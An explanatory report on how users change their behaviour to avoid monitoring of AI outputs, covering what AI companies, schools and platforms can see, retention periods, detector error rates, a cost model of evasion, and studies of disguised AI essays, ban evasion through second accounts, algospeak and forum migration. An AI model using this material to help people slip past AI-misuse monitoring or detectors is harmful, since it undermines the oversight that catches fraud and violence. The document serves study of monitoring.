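# How users change their behavior to avoid monitoring of AI outputs

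## Who watches AI outputs, and what can each watcher see?

Monitoring of AI outputs means systematically checking what people ask AI systems to produce and where the results end up. AI companies check for misuse such as fraud or planned violence. Schools, employers and scientific journals check whether people followed the rules on AI-written work, and online platforms look for spam, fake accounts and unlabeled synthetic content. These checks affect many people, since the leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

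Some users change how they work so that monitoring is less likely to catch them. Nobody follows an AI-written text all the way from prompt to publication, so what these users need to hide depends on who is watching.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to draft an article about river pollution, requests two revisions, copies the result into a word processor, rewrites the opening, submits the article for a course and posts it on a social network a week later. The AI company can see the requests, the drafts and the student's account. If the company adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its model's text, anyone with the matching key can test the article for it at any later stage. Normally, no one else sees the editing in the word processor. The teacher sees the finished article and knows how the student usually writes. The social network has the post and the history of the account that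 posted it.

The student could also have run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on a laptop, and no AI company would have seen the prompts. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a user who chooses one gives up fairly little quality.

### Four watchers

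The AI company can see the most about how a text was produced. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects ChatGPT users' prompts and uploaded files, their names, contact details, dates of birth and payment records, the IP address and device used for each visit, and the times of use. These records can help the company link two accounts even when their conversations have nothing in common. A company can refuse a request, warn the user, close the account or go to the police.

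An AI provider sees little of what happens to an output after it leaves the service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes four cases of misuse of its chatbot, Claude, and Anthropic banned the accounts in all four. One was a commercial influence operation with more than 100 fake social media accounts, which used Claude to decide when each account should like, share or comment. Anthropic knew that the operation had reached tens of thousands of real accounts. In the other three cases, which involved passwords for security cameras, fake job offers and malware, it had not confirmed that anyone used the work successfully.

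The holder of a watermark key, often the AI company itself, can test any text or image it receives, even long after the conversation ended. A positive result suggests that a certain model produced the passage, but doesn't reveal the user's name, the prompt or the purpose. A negative result is weaker evidence, since the text may come from a model without a watermark. Bengio and colleagues also warn that fairly simple processing can remove, degrade or forge such marks. The key holder can only pass the result on, unless it also has one of the other roles and can, for example, fail a student or delete a post.

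A school, journal or employer sees the finished work but usually not how it was produced. It has context that the AI company lacks, including earlier work by the same person, drafts if it asks for them, and the chance to question the author face to face. It can also impose serious penalties, such as a failed course, a rejected manuscript or a dismissal. An employer that provides the AI tool sees much more. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can read what staff write there, and OpenAI may tell an employer when somebody has opened an account with a work email address. Neither of these reveals the use of a private account on a private phone.

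The platform where a text appears sees the post, the account and how that account behaves alongside other accounts. It can label the post, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account. In the influence operation above, a platform could have noticed a hundred accounts promoting the same clients' politics, but it would not have seen the prompts that steered them, which Anthropic held.

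### From a flag to a ban or a police report

An AI company's monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that sorts requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and suspicious. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the full sequence for ChatGPT. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. When one of these tools flags an account or a conversation, trained staff review the flagged passage, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case up for closer examination.

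OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes penalties that range from warnings and limits on sharing to bans. The company considers how severe the violation is and whether the user has committed others. When it bans a user, it may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates cases that show signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, using structured criteria, and notifies the police when it judges the risk to others imminent and credible.

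Human review depends mostly on automated classifiers flagging content first. In its account of how it fights child sexual abuse material, OpenAI states that its experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it. But OpenAI also acts on reports from users, and Anthropic has an investigations team that searches summaries of large numbers of conversations for harm its routine detection missed.

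The later steps can also fail, as they did before the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the attacker's account, and the company banned it after staff reviewed it, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to the Canadian minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI did not alert the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The attacker also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing people who return after a ban, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for alerting the police, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the first account to the police under the new criteria.

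Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and it reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026. Between the two periods, appeals rose from 52,000 to 398,000 and successful appeals from 1,700 to 42,000, so the success rate rose from about 3% to nearly 11%. The bans include accounts that broke the terms of service or connected from unsupported regions, so the totals don't measure the number of dangerous users. The appeals are a poor guide to wrongful bans because Anthropic received fewer than four for every hundred bans. Account holders who didn't appeal may have broken the rules, decided an appeal wasn't worth the effort, or already moved to a new account.

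### How long the companies keep conversations

Reviewers can read only what the company still has. The table shows the main services' storage periods in late 2026. The periods for chat apps come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The periods for APIs, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model, come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and OpenAI's developer documentation.

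| Service | Ordinary conversations | Conversations under suspicion or review |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer if security or law requires it, with no fixed limit |
| Claude, personal plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
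| Gemini | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; temporary chats 72 hours | Up to 3 years once a human reviewer has seen them |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if law or protection from harm requires it |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |

Privacy settings shorten these storage periods but don't turn off monitoring. If a Gemini user stops the app from saving activity, Google stores their chats for only 72 hours but still uses them for safety purposes, partly through human review.

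Business customers can ask for zero data retention, a contract under which the AI company does not store their requests and outputs. OpenAI grants it only after approval. Even under this contract, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw particular models from the arrangement when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Classifiers still run on this traffic, but they have no stored history to use. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing checks judge each interaction individually, while some serious risks become visible only across several.

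In 2026 the two companies dealt with this gap differently. Anthropic restricted the contracts. Since June 9, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), it has stored requests to its most capable models and the resulting outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers the models, because espionage or extortion campaigns may show up only across many requests. By default no employee can read the stored text. If it is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers can be given access, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use the generally available models among these, such as Claude Fable 5.2, with zero data retention for their internal business applications. These customers are meant to move later to a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

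OpenAI kept zero data retention and in August previewed an addition called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. Unless the customer chooses to share the conversation, OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. This protects hospitals and banks from outside readers, but it also prevents the human review normally used to tell a security researcher from an attacker.

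### Measuring a monitor and its effects

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of target cases that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags.

Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays and 200 of them broke the rules by using AI. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 160 of the 200 rule-breakers and 16 of the 800 innocent students, so about one flag in eleven is wrong. If the rule-breakers learn to disguise their text and recall drops to 40%, the detector flags 80 of them and the same 16 innocent students, so one flag in six is wrong. Each flag is then weaker evidence of rule-breaking, even though the innocent students did nothing differently. AI companies also have to deal with many false alarms because they have so many users. If a classifier wrongly flagged one innocent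 user in 10,000 each week, 700 million users would yield about 70,000 false alarms a week for the reviewers.

Deterrence means that users stop or reduce a use of AI because someone monitors it. Adaptation means that they continue but change how they use AI to lower the chance of detection. Displacement is the form of adaptation in which they move the use to another account, model, service or channel that is watched less. All three can reduce the number of flagged outputs. A school that sees fewer flagged essays after buying a detector cannot tell from that number whether students are writing their own essays or disguising AI-written ones better.

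### Three groups of users

People adapt to monitoring for very different reasons. The first group is people doing harm, such as fraudsters, influence operators and would-be attackers. They expect to be banned and may plan their next account before that happens. It is hard to say how many there are. Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and similar crimes is well documented, but that systematic data on how common it is remain limited.

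A second group of users breaks a local rule, such as a school's ban on AI-written essays or an employer's ban on outside chatbots. When a student asks for an article on river pollution, the AI company sees an ordinary request and can't know what the course allows. The school knows what the course allows but doesn't see the request. These users only need to get past one reader of the finished work, which is much easier than hiding from a company that holds their payment records.

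Other users avoid monitoring without breaking any rule. A student who used AI only for permitted grammar corrections may rework sentences for fear that a detector will flag them. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may choose a temporary chat. Organizations can have similar motives. OpenAI describes customers with health data, financial records and unpublished research who would violate duties to the people they serve if the AI company stored that data. These precautions can look the same as those of someone hiding a violation, so a monitor that treats every precaution as a sign of guilt will wrongly accuse some of these users.

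## Does monitoring stop people, or make them change their method?

Whether monitoring stops people or makes them change their method depends on how much they value the use, how much a penalty would hurt them, and how hard the use is to hide.

### When hiding pays

Suppose a user gains b from a use of AI and loses L if the monitor catches it. The monitor catches open use with probability p. The user can lower that probability to p′ by changing method, at a loss of c in time, money or quality. On average, stopping is worth 0, continuing openly is worth b − pL, and changing method is worth b − c − p′L.

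Suppose a student values an AI-written essay at 40 and the penalty for cheating at −100. The school's detector catches 60% of unaltered AI essays and 10% of disguised ones. Submitting the chatbot's text unaltered has an expected value of 40 − 60 = −20, so the student won't do that. Disguising it lowers the expected penalty to 10 but takes effort. If the student counts that effort as a loss of 10, disguising the essay is worth 40 − 10 − 10 = 20, and the student does it. If the effort counts as a loss of 35, disguising is worth −5, and the student stops using AI for the essay. The student changes from disguising the essay to not using AI when the loss from effort passes 30.

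The table starts from a disguise that costs 10 and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Continuing openly | Adapting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 20 | Adapt |
| Disguise costs 35 | −20 | −5 | Stop |
| Detector catches 90% of unaltered AI essays | −50 | 20 | Adapt |
| Detector catches 40% of disguised essays | −20 | −10 | Stop |
| Penalty rises to 400 | −200 | −10 | Stop |
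| No penalty | 40 | 30 | Continue openly |

Improving the detector so that it catches 90% of unaltered AI text instead of 60% would not affect this student, who already planned to disguise the text. To stop the student, the school would have to catch more disguised essays, for example through random checks in which students explain their work. A much higher penalty would also work, but innocent students would sometimes receive it too. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, quadrupling the penalty raises an honest student's expected loss from 1 to 4.

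Users also differ in how much they gain. When the burden of the disguise is 35, a student who values the essay at 80 still adapts, while the one who values it at 40 stops. Monitoring therefore tends to stop the users who care least about what they are using the AI for. It may also fail to stop people with little to lose, such as fraudsters who expect a ban anyway.

### Rules that people can study

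*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) models a closely related problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant learns the rule and can change the features the rule uses, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. The Jury wants the rule to give correct answers despite these changes, and the Contestant wants to be accepted at the lowest cost.

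For the student, acceptance means the detector doesn't flag the essay. Disguising the essay is better than submitting it unaltered if the disguise costs less than (p − p′)L, which is 50 here. The limit in the first example was only 30 because the student could also stop.

A Jury that expects alterations should rely on features that are hard to fake, but the best rule for doing so can be very difficult to find. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general cost functions, no efficient algorithm can always get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This holds even if the Jury already knows the right answer for everyone. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, it can be intractable to find even a local optimum, meaning a rule that no small change would improve. These are worst-case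 results, so a particular school may still find a good rule, but no efficient method is guaranteed to find one in every case.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues formalized in 2020. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarizes their main point, that when people act on predictions, the predictions change the data they are about. Suppose a school trains a detector on last year's AI essays and tells students it will use the detector. This year's students disguise their text, so their essays differ from those the detector was trained on. The school retrains the detector, and the students adjust again.

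Retraining changes nothing when the detector is already the best fit to the essays that students write in response to it. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. A stable detector could still catch only the crudest copying and let most AI essays pass. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that institutions should keep adjusting their practices instead of looking for this kind of stability.

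### Habit, ignorance and conscience

Few people make this calculation. Users rarely know the probability of detection, with or without a disguise, and some don't know that they are breaking a rule. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) analyzed 634 responses to a survey of students at Middlebury College in Vermont, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025, and found that 19% of students considered the AI rules in their courses unclear. Someone who has drafted with a chatbot for two years may also continue out of habit.

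Conscience, by contrast, can lead people to follow a rule even when nobody is checking. In the same survey, 52.5% of students said they would be likely to use AI if the college allowed it freely, and only 13.3% if the college banned it. But these are stated intentions, and each student rated all the scenarios side by side, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment by Carvajal and colleagues that avoided side-by-side ratings by showing each student only one scenario, chosen at random. In that experiment, a ban lowered intended use by 20.7 percentage points among men and 37.2 among women.

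Some students still break the rules. Contractor and Reyes cite an estimate by Reiter and colleagues that 16% of university students have used AI in an exam or assignment without saying so. The estimate comes from a survey method that makes embarrassing answers easier to give.

The gain from using AI also depends on what other people do. Some Middlebury students called bans unfair because those who obey fall behind those who use AI secretly. Contractor and Reyes cite another survey, in which 39.9% of Dartmouth College undergraduates felt they had to use AI on work outside class because so many of their peers did. If some students seem to get away with using AI, the gain from using it rises for everyone else. A monitor that visibly fails could therefore encourage some students to start.

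### Fewer flags, less reliable flags

When users adapt to avoid detection, the remaining flags also become less reliable, as the earlier example of 1,000 essays showed. If 200 of the essays are again AI-written but the false positive rate is 1%, a drop in recall from 90% to 30% raises the share of flagged essays that are human-written from about 4% to 12%.

The school would see the number of flags drop from 188 to 68 and might conclude that its policy works. It could be right, but 68 flags could result from either 200 AI-written essays or 65. If 135 of the 200 students stopped using AI and the other 65 kept submitting unaltered text, the detector would flag about 59 of those 65 and 9 of the 935 honest essays, for the same total of 68.

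To tell these cases apart, the school needs a second measure that disguise doesn't affect. *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, a registered experiment, randomly varies the instructions before an online writing task, then compares the number of flagged texts with participants' own reports of AI use. If flags fell while admitted use stayed the same, disguise would be the likelier explanation.

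### A warning without a penalty

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether the threat of detection changes how people write with a chatbot. Each of the 21 participants wrote two opinion pieces of 200 to 400 words, one for remote work and one against it, with a chatbot beside the text box. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyze their text and that the study would record the score. The other nine saw no notice. Tabach assigned people to the groups alternately, not randomly, and dropouts left the groups unequal. One of the 42 texts failed validation, leaving 41.

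The notice hardly changed how much the writers copied. Tabach scored each text from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the closest single chatbot reply. The score was the highest of three measures: shared three-word sequences, the longest copied passage and the total matching text. The median was 0.978 without the notice and 0.953 with it, so the typical writer in both groups pasted a reply almost unchanged. The two groups' texts also had similar vocabulary, sentence lengths and rates of first-person words and contractions.

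The warned writers worked somewhat differently. They averaged 3.0 exchanges with the chatbot per piece, compared with 2.4 for the others, and spent about two minutes longer on each piece. Some abandoned the chatbot, but according to Tabach, no unwarned writer did. The similarity score can't distinguish a writer who pasted the first draft from one who asked for several revisions and pasted the last, so some warned writers may have adapted by having the chatbot revise its drafts.

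Tabach then gave 251 judges pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer on the same side of the question, and asked them to pick the one written by a human. The judges didn't know that both writers had a chatbot. Most decided from a preview of the first 150 words. In 1,999 comparisons, they chose the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time.

About half of the difference from 50% came from one warned writer who never sent the chatbot a message. Judges chose this writer's two texts 72% and 76% of the time, and without those texts the overall figure drops to about 52.1%. To that extent, the warned group's texts seemed more human because of deterrence rather than disguise, since a human had written some of them without the chatbot.

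Tabach reports a p-value of 0.000243, meaning guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% about once in 4,000 tries. But that calculation treats the 1,999 judgments as independent. The 41 texts can form at most 207 pairs of the kind the judges saw, so each pair was judged about ten times on average and each text almost a hundred times. If one warned writer has a lively style, nearly a hundred judgments of each of that person's texts will count in favor of the notice. Adding judges wouldn't fix this, because the study would still be comparing 12 people with 9.

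Tabach acknowledges that the p-value may be too low and plans an analysis that accounts for judges and texts appearing more than once. For now, ordinary differences between the writers could explain much or all of the 54%.

The notice also threatened no penalty. When L is 0, as in the last row of the table, a user has no reason to spend effort on a disguise. The warned writers spent extra time, which may mean that being watched affects people even when nothing is at stake, but the experiment didn't test what they would have done to protect a grade.

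### Warnings backed by penalties

Studies of plagiarism software come closer to testing this. At the medical school in Rijeka, Croatia, second-year students had to write an essay based on one of four scientific articles. In 2001/2002, teachers told 111 students only that the essay should be original. The following year, they also explained plagiarism to 87 students and strictly warned them against it. *Prevalence of plagiarism among medical students* (Bilić-Zulle, Frković and colleagues, 2005) found that the average student in these two groups had copied 19% of the text, and that the warning made no significant difference.

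In 2004/2005, the school tried a stronger approach, telling 92 students that software would check their essays and that plagiarists would be penalized. The copied share of the text was 2%, compared with 17% in the first group and 21% in the second (Bilić-Zulle, Ažman and colleagues, *Is there an effective approach to deterring students from plagiarizing?*, 2008).

That is a large drop, and it fits the model better than the idea that students just need to know the rule. But the three groups studied in different years, and the school introduced the software and the penalty together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The researchers also measured copying in the first two groups with software that counts matching phrases of six or more words, which would not distinguish a student who reworded borrowed passages from one who stopped borrowing.

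Rewording by hand takes up much of the time that copying saves. A chatbot can do the same work in seconds, so c is probably lower for today's students than it was for those in Rijeka, and the software might deter fewer of them.

Another plagiarism study found a much smaller effect. According to Tabach's summary, Batane reported in 2010 that warning students at the University of Botswana about plagiarism software reduced copying from 20.5% to 16.2%, with the most improvement in the worst cases.

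Joseph Reagle, a university teacher, saw a drop like the one in Rijeka after checking for AI text. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, he describes running an AI detector on students' short responses to course readings. The detector flagged 42% of 50 responses sampled from fall 2025 as wholly or partly AI-written. In spring 2026, he told students about the checks, gave zeros for AI-written responses and referred students who lied about them to the university's conduct office. The detector then flagged 6% of another sample of 50.

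The detector flagged 21 responses in one term and 3 in the next, a difference too large to attribute to sampling chance. False alarms can't explain much of the difference, because the detector flagged none of the 278 responses from before ChatGPT's launch. But the two terms may have had different students and readings, and Reagle's students could have either stopped using AI or learned to disguise it.

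Some students have responded to monitoring by changing their method. Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, an opinion piece, describes students who revise mainly to lower their AI score and celebrate online when AI-assisted work gets a low one. It gives no figures for how common this is. According to TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, some students now see fluent prose as a risk and aim for text just unremarkable enough to pass.

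### When the use is allowed

Monitoring can reduce AI use even when the employer permits it and it improves the work. The best evidence comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption*, for which Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to categorize images. After giving a first answer, the freelancers saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. An evaluator's ratings would help decide which 30% of them were offered the chance to repeat the job at double pay.

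Almog showed the evaluator each worker's share of correct final answers. For a randomly chosen group of workers, the evaluator also saw how often they had changed an answer after seeing the recommendation. All the workers knew what the evaluator would see and that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in another round of the same AI-assisted task.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the switch was private and in 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better. Almog told a third group that the evaluator had heard about their strong record on Upwork, but this reassurance didn't help.

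The workers seem to have feared for their reputation. Almog let them choose a trait to highlight in public feedback, and the share choosing confidence in their own judgment more than doubled when the feedback also mentioned their AI use. Their fear was realistic. Some returned for a second job rating other workers, and they marked people down slightly more for three additional switches to the AI's answer than for one mistake, even though their pay depended only on the accuracy of the worker they were paired with.

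This experiment has random assignment, real pay and observed behavior, which most of the other evidence lacks, but it couldn't show whether workers would adapt, because they had no way to follow the AI's advice in secret. In an ordinary office, they might have kept using AI without mentioning it. Almog cites a study by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey with little at stake, which is also a reason to treat the survey figures on students as too low.

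### Online surveillance after 2013

Research on how monitoring affects lawful behavior goes back further outside AI. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how extensively the agency monitored online activity. The surveillance was already under way, but public knowledge of it increased suddenly, so researchers could compare what people read and searched for before and after the revelations.

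*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics over 32 months. Average monthly views fell by about a fifth, from 2.78 million before the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance to 2.25 million after them. In a statistical model that accounted for existing trends, the immediate drop was over 30%.

News events complicate that estimate. The article on Hamas drew 1.2 million views in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, compared with an average of about 135,000 a month. When Penney excluded that article, the immediate drop shrank to just under 25%. Traffic to the whole English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that June, which leaves a drop of roughly 10 percentage points specific to the terrorism articles. Penney found no statistically significant drop in comparison groups of articles about security agencies, infrastructure and popular topics.

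Whether the effect lasted is less certain. If the Hamas article is excluded, monthly views rose before June 2013 and fell for the rest of the period. If it is included, the trend did not change significantly.

Google searches for sensitive terms also fell after the revelations. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) compared search volumes in eleven countries before and after the revelations for 282 terms that people had rated for sensitivity. In a later version of the paper, which Penney cites, searches for the sensitive terms fell by about 5%. But the researchers acknowledged, as Silicon Republic reported, that people could have typed the same terms into a search engine that keeps no record of its users.

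*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found few signs in American web data from May 2013 to January 2014 that people had switched to privacy tools. Use of a well-known anonymizing network rose by at most 10%, and only from the third to the fifth week after the first Snowden reports. Use of an anonymizing browser add-on showed no jump that could be traced to the news. Public interest in privacy returned to its earlier level or below, although the media coverage continued. The study had no user numbers for private search engines, so it can't rule out that some of the missing Google searches went there.

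Most people who reacted seem to have chosen the easiest precautions. In a Pew Research Center survey (2015), 25% of Americans who knew of the surveillance programs said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat. Pew also found that 11% had avoided search terms they thought might attract scrutiny, and that few had taken more sophisticated steps to hide their activity.

Under the cost model, this may be because most people gain little from satisfying a passing curiosity about terrorism, and skipping the article takes less effort than learning to use an anonymizing tool. If AI users respond the same way, monitoring will easily deter people with idle or embarrassing questions, but a student who needs the grade or a fraudster who earns a living from the account will have more reason to find a way around it.

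## What happened when social media users adapted to moderation?

Social media companies have been filtering their users' posts for well over a decade, longer than anyone has monitored chatbots. Because most posts are public, researchers could watch how people responded. Some users respelled or replaced forbidden words, some moved to other sites, and in China many learned to get around the national firewall.

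### Misspelled and missing hashtags

In 2012, after press reports about blogs that glorified eating disorders, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr announced restrictions on such content. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) describes how all three began to show a help message to people who searched for certain hashtags, and how Instagram also blocked the results of some searches. Hashtags are convenient to police because users write them to label what their photos are about, which software of that period often got wrong.

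Some users began to misspell the tags. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied the new spellings, and the university summarized the results in *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). Posts under the misspelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts by the larger community of people with eating disorders. According to the summary's headline, banning words also makes things worse, but this comparison alone can't establish that. The people most attached to the community had the most reason to learn the new spellings, so the misspelled tags may have attracted people who were already the most ill. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links to organizations that offer help.

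*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) tracked variant spellings of hashtags across more than two million Instagram posts and found that they became more common over time. A filter with a fixed list of banned tags would have missed more and more of them. But evasion may not explain all of the growth. Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive spelling also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders.

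Gerrard looked for posts with no hashtags. Instagram blocked searches for certain tags but not for people whose account names or profiles contained the same terms, and Gerrard found 74 public accounts this way. Only 561 of their 1,612 posts (35%) had a hashtag. On Tumblr, which recommended accounts to anyone who followed a relevant keyword, 218 of 1,000 posts from 50 accounts (22%) had one.

These users identified themselves in other ways, such as abbreviations in their profiles and a recognizable style of photograph. Many profiles also carried a disclaimer that the account didn't promote anything, and some users named a backup account in case the platform closed the main one. Gerrard needed a long time to learn these signals, so a paid moderator with a few seconds per post could easily miss them.

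It is less clear that moderation caused the shortage of hashtags. Gerrard had no figures from before 2012 and no ordinary accounts for comparison. Tumblr users also tagged less than Instagram users, although Tumblr did not block searches and only showed a message. If blocking were the main reason users dropped tags, we would expect Instagram users to tag less, unless the two platforms' users already had different tagging habits.

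Gerrard's evidence on recommendations is more direct. Gerrard didn't post, follow any users or like any posts, but did follow keywords on Tumblr, browse related collections on Pinterest and save posts on Instagram. All three platforms then recommended more of the same material, and Pinterest emailed it almost daily. People already in the community didn't need the search function that the platforms were policing.

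### Substitute words on TikTok

TikTok users replace words they expect the platform to penalize, writing "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex", a practice known as algospeak. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, found that algospeak helps creators avoid penalties but often makes it harder to produce good videos.

The same three researchers interviewed 19 creators in the United States, Britain and Canada in the summer of 2022. They found candidates by searching TikTok for 70 known substitutes and wrote to 198 people, so the interviews can't show how common the practice is. Most of the 19 made videos about harmless subjects such as sex education, gay and lesbian life, books or comedy.

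Many creators had started using substitutes for sensitive words after TikTok removed or restricted a video without a reason they could accept. TikTok removed one video by a creator who taught about sexual assault after the creator wrote out "harassment", but a version with the word partly masked stayed up. It also removed another creator's sex education diagram but left up hate speech and explicit videos that the creator kept seeing. These creators adapted because of false positives, and their substitutes then made them look more like people with something to hide.

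Fourteen of the 19 creators thought that algospeak worked, and one put its success rate at about 90%. Twelve had noticed that TikTok came to recognize the substitutes over time. Some responded with newer words, and others with emoji, gestures or whispering. Their success rates are impressions, because none of them could compare the same video with and without the substitutes.

### Words that may never have been on a list

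Some users avoid words that no platform has restricted. *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, describes people who avoid any mention of violence, race, mental health or politics "just in case". In August 2025, the Daily Dot reported that TikTok users were calling protests "music festivals" because they thought the platform suppressed posts about protests.

After a US-led group of investors took over TikTok's American business in early 2026, users again accused the app of suppressing political topics. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) describes research that contradicted them. That research covers at most the first few weeks after the takeover, so it doesn't show whether the protesters of 2025 were wrong.

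A user who always writes "music festival" because they believe the platform suppresses "protest" never finds out what would have happened to a post that said "protest", so the belief is hard to correct. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) points out that people's responses to their beliefs about an algorithm end up shaping it, whether or not the beliefs are correct. If enough people avoid a word, posts containing it become rare, and an outsider counting them can't easily tell whether users are avoiding the word or the platform is filtering it.

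### Moving to another forum or another site

Reddit consists of thousands of forums called subreddits. In 2015 it closed several for violating its anti-harassment policy, including r/fatpeoplehate and a forum devoted to racism against Black people. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to test whether the closures had reduced hateful behavior or only moved it elsewhere on the site.

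Many other subreddits took in an influx of users from the closed forums, but hate speech there did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the problem did not spread across Reddit. It is weaker evidence about how each user behaved after moving, since a large forum can take in some hostile newcomers without much change in its average level of hate speech. A count of hateful words would also miss anyone who had switched to coded language.

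The closures helped less outside Reddit. According to the BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*, many users who left Reddit went to social networks that didn't moderate what they wrote. The researchers concluded that the ban "likely did not make the internet safer or less hateful".

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studies two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit sanctioned them, and urged their members to move there. r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers looked for sudden changes in activity and content at the time of the move, and traced individual users from Reddit to the new sites.

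Both communities became less active after moving, with fewer posts and fewer newcomers, but former members of r/The_Donald became more hostile. Tracking individual users matters here because the most committed members are the most likely to move. If the milder members stay behind, the average post becomes more hostile even though no individual's behavior has changed.

Whether such a move reduces total hostility depends on the size of both effects. Suppose 1,000 members write ten posts each and 5% of the posts are hostile, for a total of 500 hostile posts. Then 400 members move and post as often as before, while the other 600 stop posting. If 10% of the movers' posts are hostile, the total falls to 400, but if 15% are, it rises to 600. In both cases the moderation would look completely successful on the original platform, because none of these members' hostile posts would appear there.

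Reddit's users could move their forums to other websites, but many readers didn't follow. Moving also made the forums harder for new members to discover, because they had to find a separate website instead of coming across a subreddit while reading about something else.

### What a sudden block taught Instagram's users in China

China's national firewall blocks many foreign websites. People can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad, but most don't bother. On September 28, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram too.

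Two days later, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. At one point, users of one discussion forum were posting several new VPN tutorials every minute. The Open Technology Fund, which supports efforts against internet censorship, points out that these people could have installed a VPN earlier to read other blocked sites. They installed one only when they lost something they used every day, and it also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia.

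Most of the effort of using a VPN is in learning how. Someone who has learned in order to keep using Instagram can visit the next blocked site with almost no extra effort. A sudden block of a popular service can therefore weaken older blocks that had worked well. This is less likely when censors act gradually or block something few people already use, since fewer people then have a reason to learn.

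App rankings show how popular VPNs became, but not how many Instagram users gave up or how long the others kept using a VPN. The Open Technology Fund stresses that the firewall still works most of the time. Even small obstacles keep many people away from information they don't badly want, as when readers of Wikipedia's terrorism articles stayed away after 2013.

People can also become more willing to evade censorship when they want information more. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found that the pandemic had this effect in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*. People following the crisis closely also came across politically sensitive material unrelated to the virus.

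### Can language models read the codes?

A list of banned words misses any new word that users invent. A language model might infer the word's meaning from context, and platforms are moving toward using such models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes how systems that read a written policy and apply it to each post are replacing older classifiers such as Perspective API, which many prominent platforms used.

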